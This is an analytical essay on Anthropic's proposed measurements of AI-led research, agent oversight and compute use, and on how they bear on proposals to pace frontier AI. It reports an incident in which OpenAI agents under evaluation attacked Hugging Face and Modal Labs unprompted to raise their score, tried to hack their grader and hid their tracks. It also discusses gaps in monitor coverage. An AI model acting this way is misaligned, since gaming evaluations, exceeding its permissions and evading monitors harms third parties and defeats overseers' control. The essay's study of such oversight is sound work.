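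Companies in other industries publish commercially sensitive figures because the law requires it. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) give the example of oil and gas producers, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires to report their output, average sale price and average production cost under common definitions. They want the SEC to do something similar for frontier AI. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public in October 2026, and they point out that the filing omits how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use and how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, its models handle for customers.

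The comparison is a good answer to the claim that no company could survive such openness. It works less well as a model for what Anthropic proposed:

- *Purpose.* Strauss and O'Reilly write for investors, who need to know whether a company's computing capacity will earn a return. Revenue per token wouldn't show how much of the research AI is doing or whether anyone is checking it.
- *Units.* A barrel of oil is the same at every company. Even the token still lacks a common definition, by Strauss and O'Reilly's account, and "a task that AI leads" is much vaguer than a token.
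- *What readers can do.* An investor who dislikes the numbers can sell the shares. A citizen who thinks AI is moving too fast can only try to persuade a company or a government to act.

Financial reporting shows that a regulator can make competing companies publish figures based on common definitions. For AI research, someone would still have to create the definitions and attach consequences to the figures.

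### Figures as targets

Under Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for tests of whether AI systems misbehave. If a developer trains a model on the tests, a good score becomes less informative.

The same thing could happen to Anthropic's measurements, though these examples are hypothetical. Suppose a law slowed down any lab in which AI led more than half the research. A lab near the limit could have an employee formally approve each choice Claude made, and count the work as a collaboration. If the public thought worse of labs whose monitors blocked more dangerous actions, a lab could lower its count by making its monitor less strict. A lab that wanted to look responsible could relabel some ordinary research as safety research and report using a larger share of its compute for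 safety.

A limit on pretraining loss alone would have a similar problem. A lab could stay within the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

The best reply is to use several figures together. Chan and colleagues emphasize that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and that different metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, they would be concerned if a lab used AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI's work. A lab would have to distort several records consistently to hide that. Anthropic's choice of compute as a metric also helps, because the company considers it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Evaluators with access to the underlying records could catch a change in labels.

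These defenses are probably adequate for now, when little depends on the figures. But labs will have far more to gain from manipulating the figures if a government uses them to decide who may train the next model. It is still better to start reporting now, because a record from before the figures could lead to any penalty would give evaluators something to compare later reports with.

### Headlines and advertising

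Most people who heard about the September post heard one number, 26%. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) put it in the headline, as did several other outlets. The number doesn't imply that Claude does a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself or that research goes 26% faster, though a reader could easily conclude either. The compute figures are also easy to misread. IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute that goes to safety doesn't represent the company's whole safety effort. Someone who misses this will underestimate that effort.

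Mistakes like these could lead to bad policy. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could push decision-makers toward hasty responses, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Their warning is about the pace of progress, but an alarming and badly understood statistic could plausibly have the same effect. They also note that faster progress might prompt useful reforms.

Still, if labs kept their figures private, people would form beliefs about what happens inside them from rumors, executives' remarks and informal estimates, which are at least as easy to misread and much harder to correct. When a lab publishes the definition behind a number, a journalist or critic can point out what the number doesn't mean. This is a reason to publish the definition and the main caveat right next to the figure, where a reporter will see them.

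Misleading figures can also benefit the company that publishes them. A high automation share, for example, can serve as advertising for Claude, whatever Anthropic intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* suggests that the labs' policy papers may serve as "reputational insurance", which lets a company say later that it warned everyone without having had to slow down. The article also allows that the labs may sincerely want rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves. Linford questions the evidence rather than the motive, arguing that a figure a company publishes about itself remains a claim until an outsider it doesn't control has verified it.

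Calvin's use of the 26% against Anthropic is a partial answer, because figures that critics can quote make risky advertising. But it doesn't address selective publication. Chan and colleagues expect organizations with strong results on tests of AI research ability to share them voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, and to omit weak results or publish them selectively. Anthropic wrote in its May agenda that the Institute's work may lead the company to share data it otherwise wouldn't. The real test will be whether Anthropic publishes an embarrassing figure, such as a rise in the share of agent activity that escapes monitoring. Anthropic would find it much harder to leave such a figure out if it had committed beforehand to publication dates and fixed definitions.

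## How does the proposal serve Amodei's call to slow down?

Anthropic wrote in its September post that the world was considering "slowing the pace of frontier AI development" and linked those words to Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic meant the measurements for people weighing his proposal, so the measurements' value depends partly on whether they would help carry it out.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

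In January 2026 Amodei already described AI as an existential risk, but he thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, an introduction to a French translation of the essay, Puel (2026) treats Amodei's September position as a reversal. Amodei gave two reasons for the change.

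One reason Amodei gave for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled gave this reason some independent support.

The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the computing company Modal Labs. Nobody had asked them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an autonomous effort to score higher on the evaluation, and Amodei adds that the agents also tried to hack into the program grading them. OpenAI's chief executive,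 Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training its models.

The incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast, and a reader can take the incident as a warning without accepting the dates. Amodei also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The agents were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders see little of that kind of internal work.

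People have proposed slowing or pausing AI since at least 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model's aims match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels, and used it for alignment work, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

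A skeptic could reply that next year's models will be even more informative, so the same reasoning would always favor waiting a little longer before slowing down. Amodei would presumably answer that the dangerous models are now too close for that. Extra time would be useful, but his plan also has to deal with the objection he raised in January, that democracies may lose their lead in that time if labs in other countries keep going at full speed.

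### The three steps

Even with pacing, Amodei expects progress to still seem fast. But companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company hosts outsiders, such as staff from METR. They check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
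2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.
3. *Global coordination.* The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

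Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators. Puel notes that no lab had previously promised steps like this without waiting for others, but calls the commitment modest. That seems right, since a lab can host evaluators and still train its next model as fast as before. Amodei values the evaluators because they could check whether a lab kept a later promise to slow down. Anthropic expects them to monitor figures like the three in its post, which is the main way the measurements connect to his plan.

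### Who supported a slowdown?

Anthropic had been moving toward this position for some months. In June, *When AI builds itself* described several possible futures, including one in which AI progress stalls. Anthropic thought this unlikely, though it would give societies the most time to adapt. The company was more worried about futures in which AI development keeps getting faster, because societies would have far less time to prepare. The report also called for a verifiable way to slow or pause development, which The Next Web considered its most significant part.

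The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary but, as The Decoder reported, did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wrote that the tools for coordinating a slowdown did not exist yet.

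The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei, Clark and Kaplan signed for Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement, in which the company connected the letter to its June research.

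A letter this cautious could attract people who disagree about what to do next. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went much further, comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that survival depended on coordinating to slow down the race.

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which may build the same dangerous systems anyway. A lab might agree to slow down if the others did too, but it would need some way to see whether they had, and visibility could help with that.

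Amodei's essay appeared days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed the essay the same day. Altman had already said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

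The reported replies were about slowing down in general, and none discussed the metrics, which Anthropic had not yet published. Agreeing that the frontier should slow down commits a company to little until someone specifies by how much and how others would know. In July, The Next Web had mentioned that Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch, but that review would mainly cover finished models, not the work that produces them. OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's approach with Pachocki's proposal in November, though the proposal involved pretraining loss, which was not among Anthropic's three measurements.

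Coordination between companies may also need help from the US government, which was not obviously willing to give it. Above its report on the essay, the Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted President Trump's remark that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns.

### What would a slowdown have to measure?

If several labs agreed to slow down, they would need a baseline, which is a record of how fast each lab was moving before the agreement. They would also need a way to tell whether a lab had slowed, and a trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance for slowing down or speeding up again.

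The effect of a slowdown depends on the baseline. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, halving it would only return the company to its earlier pace. The time gained also depends on how close the danger is. If models would reach a critical level in one year at the present pace, halving the pace gains another year, which is the low end of what Amodei hopes for. If they would reach it in six months, labs would have to cut their pace to a third to gain the same year.

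A baseline can also favor one company over another. Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 100 on some scale, a rival's scores 60, and both labs gain 20 points a quarter. If both halve their pace, the rival needs four quarters instead of two to reach the leader's present level. If they agree that neither will go beyond 120 until safety work has caught up, the leader has to stop after one quarter and the rival reaches the same score after three.

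Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its rivals would have good reason to examine any rule that starts from each lab's current pace.

### What could each measurement do?

The share of AI R&D that AI leads would be a poor measure of speed. It could stay at 26% while a lab doubled its number of agents and experiments. It could also rise during a slowdown, if the lab handed more of its safety research to AI.

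It would work better as a trigger, because Amodei fears that AI will take over its own development faster than people can follow. Labs could agree to stop for an outside review before AI led more than a certain share of the work. Kaplan describes the goal similarly, as avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

A trigger is useful only if people can tell whether a lab has reached it, which can be difficult. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If evaluators with that much access can't be more certain, a pacing agreement would need either a more precise threshold or someone with the authority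 to decide unclear cases.

The oversight measurement doesn't show how fast a lab is moving either. But Amodei wants slower progress so that safety work can keep up, and this measurement bears most directly on whether it is keeping up. Before speeding up again, a lab might therefore have to use the measurement to show that it could monitor and stop its agents to an agreed standard. The measurement could also give an early warning if monitoring got worse as the number of agents grew. Pachocki's proposal has a similar structure, with milestones for understanding and monitoring AI.

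High average coverage may hide a disaster. If a lab's monitors covered 99.9% of a million actions by agents, 1,000 actions would still go unchecked, and a few of those might be enough to start an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Puel writes that the agents in that incident also hid their tracks, and a lab can't count what its monitors fail to notice. Evaluators would have to test the monitoring itself before anyone relied on it to let a lab speed up.

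Compute comes closest to showing whether a lab has slowed down. In a passage that Wheatley quotes, Anthropic thought compute could be "a critical lever in a future pacing effort" because it is among the inputs that outsiders can verify most easily. Chips are physical objects that use electricity and cost money, so a lab would probably find it harder to hide a large training run than to change its account of who led a project. Compute records could confirm a pause like OpenAI's after the Hugging Face incident. Without them, outsiders had to take Altman's word that OpenAI had paused.

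Shares of compute are not enough for this, though. A lab that cut training from 50% to 40% of its compute while doubling its total supply would be using 60% more compute for training than before. Evaluators would need to see the totals, even if the public saw only the shares. Compute figures also don't reflect improvements in methods. A lab that learned to train equally good models with half the compute could halve the compute it uses for training without slowing down, and Anthropic's June tests suggest AI is getting good at finding such improvements.

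Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate on pacing, so the September figures are a useful baseline from before any such agreement. Because the expected shift depends on coordination, later figures may not show Anthropic slowing down by itself. Under an agreement, safety work would probably get a larger share of compute, and monitoring would probably improve. The share of research that AI leads could rise or fall, so a change in it would be weak evidence about pacing.

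None of the three tracks how quickly models improve, which is what Amodei wants to slow. An agreement would have to add some measure of results, such as the test scores of a lab's internal models, an outside estimate like METR's, or pretraining loss.

### Is visibility worth having if nobody slows down?

On 6 September, six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI made a case for visibility that was based on democracy and holds whether or not anyone slows down. OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people everywhere need to understand where frontier AI is likely to go if they are to have a meaningful voice in how it develops. It considered transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside labs.

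Visibility would also help people prepare for stronger models. The steep rise in AI-led research at Anthropic during 2026 is a reason to expect such models soon, and governments and companies can use that warning to strengthen their defenses. Chan and colleagues intend their metrics partly for labs designing safety frameworks and researchers studying how AI develops, and neither group needs a slowdown to use them. Early warning may even be more useful if nobody slows down, because there will be less time to prepare.

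But information does not restrain a lab by itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator who publicizes a dangerous trend may embarrass a lab into changing course but can't order it to stop. Without a slowdown, better figures would probably help people prepare for harm more than they would prevent it.

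### Could pacing work without public figures?

In principle, evaluators could confirm to the other labs, or to a government, that a lab was keeping to an agreement, and publish only their verdict. Bank supervisors can act on what they find without publishing all of it. The confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend would fit such an arrangement. METR's November assessment worked partly this way, since METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk without most of the supporting evidence.

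Published figures matter most while pacing is voluntary. Much of what would deter a lab from breaking a voluntary agreement is the reaction of employees, customers and the public, who would first have to find out about it. A private arrangement could be enough under a law like the one Amodei outlined in November, because a regulator could act on confidential evidence against a lab that broke its limit.

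The three measurements would help less with global coordination. A government is unlikely to slow its own labs just because a foreign company has published a percentage, and it would want evidence it could check. Compute is the most promising of the three because inspectors might be able to count chips or measure electricity use without learning much about a lab's methods, whereas judging whether AI "led" a task requires access to the lab's staff and records.

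Publication also affects who sets the pace. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest are not aligned, and that society can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. If labs chose their own limits and showed the figures only to evaluators, the public would have to trust those evaluators to tell a cautious limit from a convenient one. Such an agreement might still slow AI down, but the labs would decide by how much, and Anthropic says it wants society to make that choice.

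## How is AI's share of AI research measured?

The 26% in the September headlines comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Anthropic listed the tasks its staff do when they build models, had Claude find out how each task is now done, and had a second Claude rate how much of it AI does. Choices at each step can change the percentage.

### Epoch AI's scale

Anthropic took its rating scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a June post by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks each involves, and economists use it to study automation. For AI research it is far too coarse. The first task it lists for the closest occupation is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore drew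 up their own list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5:

| Level | AI's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing to the task. |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for looking things up or polishing text, but the work is done as before. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task. A person does most of the driving and reviews everything. |
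| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction. A person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from start to finish after a general request. A person supervises, corrects and approves. |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. |

The three highest levels are easiest to tell apart with an example. Training data reaches a model through a pipeline, a chain of programs that collect text, clean it and pass it on. Suppose one of these programs crashes overnight.

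- At AL3, an engineer notices the crash and asks Claude to search the logs. Claude finds two possible causes. The engineer decides which is more likely, has Claude write a fix for it, runs the test and restarts the pipeline.
- At AL4, the engineer tells Claude to find out why the pipeline failed and repair it. Claude traces the cause, writes and tests a fix, and explains what it did. The engineer reads the explanation, perhaps asks for a change, and approves the restart.
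- At AL5, an automatic alert starts Claude. It repairs and restarts the pipeline before anyone arrives at work, and perhaps nobody ever looks at what it did.

Claude might write the same fix in all three cases. The level depends on who noticed the problem, who made the decisions and who had to approve the result, so a count of the code Claude wrote can't distinguish AL3 from AL4.

Written records can't always separate them either. An engineer might think about a problem for an hour and then send Claude a one-line request that contains the answer. The engineer did the hardest part, but in the records this looks like AL4 because the request is short and Claude does everything that follows.

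The top of the scale is also a little vague. Epoch AI allows "little or no human involvement" at AL5, but IT之家 describes Anthropic's AL5 as needing no human at all. If someone skims a weekly summary of Claude's repairs, a strict rater would choose AL4 and a looser one AL5. Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective" and invited others to find better methods.

### From work records to a percentage

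Anthropic kept the scale but made its own list of tasks, working from records of what its staff had done. Anthropic built the index in six steps:

1. *Sample the staff.* For each week of July 2026, Anthropic drew a random sample of 20% of the staff whose work was relevant.
2. *Extract tasks.* From their work records, Slack messages and other documents, it compiled about 15,000 tasks in model development.
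3. *Group them.* It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, or nodes. Of these, 378 are at the finest level, and the other 164 are broader headings.
4. *Freeze the list.* The categories then stay fixed, so that a later reading covers the same kinds of work as an earlier one.
5. *Gather evidence.* A Claude agent investigates how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
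6. *Assign levels.* A separate Claude model, the judge, reads the evidence and gives the task a level from AL0 to AL5.

Anthropic started from records, whereas Epoch AI relied on published literature and brainstorming. People who list tasks from memory tend to include the ones they think of as research and leave out the dull ones. Anthropic had about 15,000 real examples, or roughly 40 for each of the finest categories, so it was much less likely to overlook ordinary work.

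The July measurement was more likely to miss rare work. Anthropic may choose the design of a new model family only once or twice a year, and might not do so in July. The method also relies on records. Agents log almost everything they do, but Claude has no way to find a question that two researchers settled over lunch. Both gaps probably make AI's share look larger than it is, because people have kept the most control over choosing what to work on.

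Separating the Claude agent that gathers evidence from the judge is sensible, because a single model that did both could settle on a level early and then look for evidence to support it. But the judge has only the evidence the agent gathers, so if the agent overlooks a person's contribution, the judge probably will too.

Anthropic let outside experts look for weaknesses in its proposed measurements at a workshop, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Park's (2026) Korean summary of the post.

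### What the index showed

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the AI R&D that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

If over 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or higher and 26% was at AL4, at least 64% was at AL3. So in most of this research, Claude was already doing large pieces of the work while a person made the decisions.

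This helps explain how the headline figure could rise so steeply in six months. The share at AL4 counts only tasks that have passed a threshold. A model can get better at a task for a year without changing the count, until one more improvement, or a manager's decision to trust the model, moves the task past the threshold. If many tasks are close to the threshold, they can pass it at about the same time. A jump from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The figure could also rise quickly again, because so much work is one level below AL4.

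It also makes the headline figure sensitive to the judge. Claude's share would have been at least 32% if the judge had been slightly more lenient and moved one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level, and about 23% if it had been slightly stricter and moved one in ten of the AL4 tasks down.

The trend is more reliable than the level. If the judge always rates AI's share slightly too high, it does so in both February and August, so this constant bias can't explain a rise from 1% to 26%. But the comparison holds only if Anthropic keeps the same judge. When it switches to a newer Claude, it will need to have the new model rate some of the old months again to distinguish changes in the work from changes in the judge.

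### How well did the judge agree with staff?

Anthropic tested the model's ratings by comparing them with its employees' ratings. The model and an employee gave the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees gave the same level only 35% of the time.

A rater can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most typical answer, so the model's higher agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean it is better at this than people are. Suppose that for every task half of the staff would choose a certain level, a quarter the level above and a quarter the level below. Two staff members picked at random would agree 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). A model with no more information than the staff would agree with them 50% of the time if it always chose the middle level.

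The published gap is wider than this can explain. If staff matched the model on 59% of ratings and missed by one level on another 38%, two people who rated the same tasks independently should have matched each other at least 42% of the time (0.59² + 0.19² + 0.19²), but the actual figure was 35%. The difference could come from a small sample, a different set of tasks for the staff pairs, or staff seeing the model's answer before giving their own. The last would matter most, because people tend to drift toward an answer they have already seen, and the 59% would then overstate how much staff agreed with the model.

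The 97% agreement within one level is the least informative of the three figures. Most of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so a rater that gave every task AL3 would score very well on this measure, yet it would rate no task as led by Claude. Exact agreement is more informative because the headline depends entirely on telling AL3 from AL4. The model and staff differed on about four ratings in ten.

Disagreements on single tasks affect the total less if the judge rates about as many tasks too high as too low, because the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of categories. Errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out.

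### What agreement can't prove

AI models used as judges can make errors mostly in one direction. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had AI models judge whether a chatbot's answers broke certain rules. In one case, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when the rule was part of a longer rulebook. These inconsistencies almost always made the judge more lenient, and they became more common with longer rulebooks in every model tested.

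Anthropic's judge chooses among six levels and doesn't apply a long rulebook, so the finding may not apply to it. But the finding does show that a judge can repeatedly err in the same direction for reasons unrelated to the case it is judging.

Raters can agree because they share the same mistake. Suppose the records include Claude's repair of the pipeline but not the conversation in which an engineer told a colleague what was wrong. The Claude agent reports that Claude found the cause, the Claude judge rates the task AL4, and a third Claude reading the same evidence confirms the rating. All three are wrong because the engineer had already found the cause. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) addresses this problem in panels of AI judges by giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. By that standard, a second Claude's agreement with the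 first should add relatively little confidence in the rating.

The comparison with staff is more valuable, because employees can remember things that nobody wrote down. But it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys, as METR (2026) discussed in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. People who work with Claude all day may also come to share its account of who did what, particularly if they rely on its summaries to recall a project. And two employees agree only 35% of the time, so staff opinion isn't a firm standard for judging a model.

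The agreement figures are decent evidence that the judge applies the scale roughly as Anthropic's employees would, but they don't show that the employees would apply it correctly.

A stronger test would compare the levels with objective evidence. Anthropic did this in a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where it checked labels assigned by a model against automatic records. For the index, it could count how often a person stepped in, changed the plan or rejected the result in a sample of tasks rated AL4. If people had redirected Claude ten times during a typical "led" task, the judge would be too generous. Park suggests having outsiders, or models from other companies, check the judge. Another company's model would be less likely to make the same mistakes as Claude, but it could still miss whatever the records leave out.

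### How weighting changes the share

Even with perfect ratings, someone has to decide how much each task counts. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. They describe a month at a lab with only four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Level | Times done | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing failed data jobs | AL4 | 600 | 100 |
| Writing code for tests of the model | AL3 | 150 | 400 |
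| Interpreting experiments | AL3 | 45 | 300 |
| Choosing the next large training run | AL2 | 5 | 200 |
| *Total* | | 800 | 1,000 |

AI leads only the repairs. Repairs are one of the four kinds of work (25%), but they make up 600 of the 800 jobs that people or AI completed (75%) and took 100 of the 1,000 hours (10%). Each percentage is a correct measure of how much of the lab's work AI leads.

AI's share also depends on how a lab divides the list. If the lab split repairs into three categories by kind of failure and counted every category equally, AI would lead three of six categories, and its share would rise from 25% to 50% even though nothing at the lab had changed. Epoch AI's rule was to split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That rule is reasonable for tracking automation, but it isn't designed to make the categories equal in size or importance.

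If each of the 378 finest categories on Anthropic's list counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting by hours would be better for judging how much human labor AI has replaced. Neither method is ideal for someone worried about losing control of AI development, because the five decisions about training runs in the example may affect the next model more than all 600 repairs. Epoch AI acknowledges a version of this problem. Nobody yet knows which tasks AI must take over before runaway progress can happen, and people would need to know that to predict it from such a scale.

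Publishing the levels for broad areas of work alongside the total would help, because two very different labs could report the same total. AI might lead 26% of the work in every area at one lab, and nearly all the engineering but none of the decisions about research at the other.

### A share is not a speed-up

AI's share of the work affects how fast research goes, but only loosely, as a second illustration shows. Suppose that a project used to take 100 hours of staff time. AI takes over 26 of those hours completely, so that they cost people no time at all, and the other 74 hours go on exactly as before. Staff now finish in 74 hours what used to take 100, and the gain is:

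1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

They work about 1.35 times as fast. A faster AI wouldn't help any further, because the remaining 74 hours set the limit. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. The Next Web notes that Anthropic called its own shortage of human code reviewers a textbook case.

The assumptions behind 1.35 overstate the gain in one way and understate it in another. A person still supervises and approves the work at AL4, and if that took a tenth of the time the tasks used to take, the gain would fall to about 1.31. But AI was also doing large pieces of the work at AL3. If 64% of the hours were at that level and AI halved them, the project would need only 42 hours of staff time (none for the AL4 work, 32 for the AL3 work and 10 for the rest), and staff would work almost 2.4 times as fast. The headline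 share is 26% in all three cases.

The calculation also works only if the 26% is a share of hours. At the imaginary lab with four kinds of work, AI led 75% of the jobs, but those jobs took only 10% of the hours. Removing those hours would make staff 1.11 times as fast.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* warns that a fivefold gain in labor need not make research five times faster, because research needs more than labor. By Redwood Research's rough formula, described earlier, a 1.35-fold gain in labor would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.12. Doubling the pace of progress would take a little over a fivefold gain in labor by that formula, and about an eightfold gain by Redwood's understanding of a model from the AI Futures Project.

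Other evidence suggests a larger effect at Anthropic than this arithmetic does. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge per day. Because code is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa tried several standard economic models of how more code leads to more research. All of them estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, which Anthropic's own caveat about the eightfold figure makes doubtful. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

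METR's estimate that the pace has doubled points the same way. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes that estimate as a comparison with a year earlier. None of this contradicts the 26%. A lab could go twice as fast with AI leading a quarter of its work, if AI also helped a great deal with the rest. It could also hardly speed up even though AI led half of its work, if that half had never taken people much time.

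### When the work itself changes

Anthropic froze its list of tasks, which made it possible to compare one month with another. Statistical agencies similarly measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. If the basket changed every month, nobody could tell whether prices had risen or people had bought different things. The drawback is that a list of the tasks Anthropic's staff did in July 2026 will leave out any work they take up later, just as a basket from 1990 contains no smartphones.

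AI has already changed what Anthropic's staff do. According to *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the company's study of its own employees, nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude's help. This included exploratory work, fixes for small annoyances, and nice-to-have tools that had never been worth the effort. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because it ignores how AI changes the work that a company does.

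That goes too far if the aim is to know whether people still make the decisions in the work they have always done. A fixed list answers that question quite well for a few months, but over a longer period it can overstate or understate AI's share.

The index can make people look less important than they are. When AI takes over a task, employees usually move on to other work, such as checking the output of agents or planning work for them. If those jobs are missing from the July list, the index could approach 100% at a lab where everyone is still busy and making the important choices.

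A task list based on human work can also hide what AI is doing. Agents might run thousands of small experiments that no human team would have attempted, and the list would have no category for them. Some old tasks may disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarizing results, which human researchers need but AI systems may not if they can communicate in other ways. If staff still wrote a few by hand, the index would count the task as human work long after it had stopped mattering. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research at all, in which case the list would miss most of what was going on.

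The task list also complicates comparisons with earlier months. Anthropic drew it from July, when Claude was already doing much of the work, so it probably includes tasks that hardly existed in February. Comparing the two months on this list shows how the automation of July's tasks changed. A list drawn up in February might have given a different increase.

Statistical agencies periodically replace an aging basket and calculate both the old and new versions for an overlapping period. Anthropic could do the same by sampling its records again each year and publishing one month's share on both lists. The gap between the two shares would show how much accuracy the index had lost by keeping its list fixed, and a large gap would mean the work had changed enough to make the old trend misleading. Anthropic could also publish how much of the newly sampled work fits none of the 542 categories, which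 would give readers some idea of the gap before the new list was ready.

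## What do the figures on agent oversight and computing power show?

The Automation Index measures how much of the work Claude does, and Anthropic's second measurement concerns whether anyone checks that work. Wheatley notes that agents delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so one request from an employee can start far more activity than the employee will read.

### Coverage, delay and escalation

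Park's Korean summary names the three quantities Anthropic uses to describe oversight:

- *Coverage* is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, an automatic system that looks for dangerous behavior.
- *Review delay*, which Anthropic calls review latency, is how long it takes for an action to get a review.
- *Escalation rate* is how often the monitoring stops an action or passes it on for a closer look.

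Agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, or more than 1.3 million an hour, so delays in reviewing their work matter. A review that comes an hour late can still keep a faulty experiment out of the next model, but it can't retrieve data that an agent has sent outside the company. IT之家 describes one system that checks actions before they happen and can block or change them, and another that reviews what agents have already done and flags transcripts of their work for further checks.

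Anthropic's snapshot for August looked like this:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
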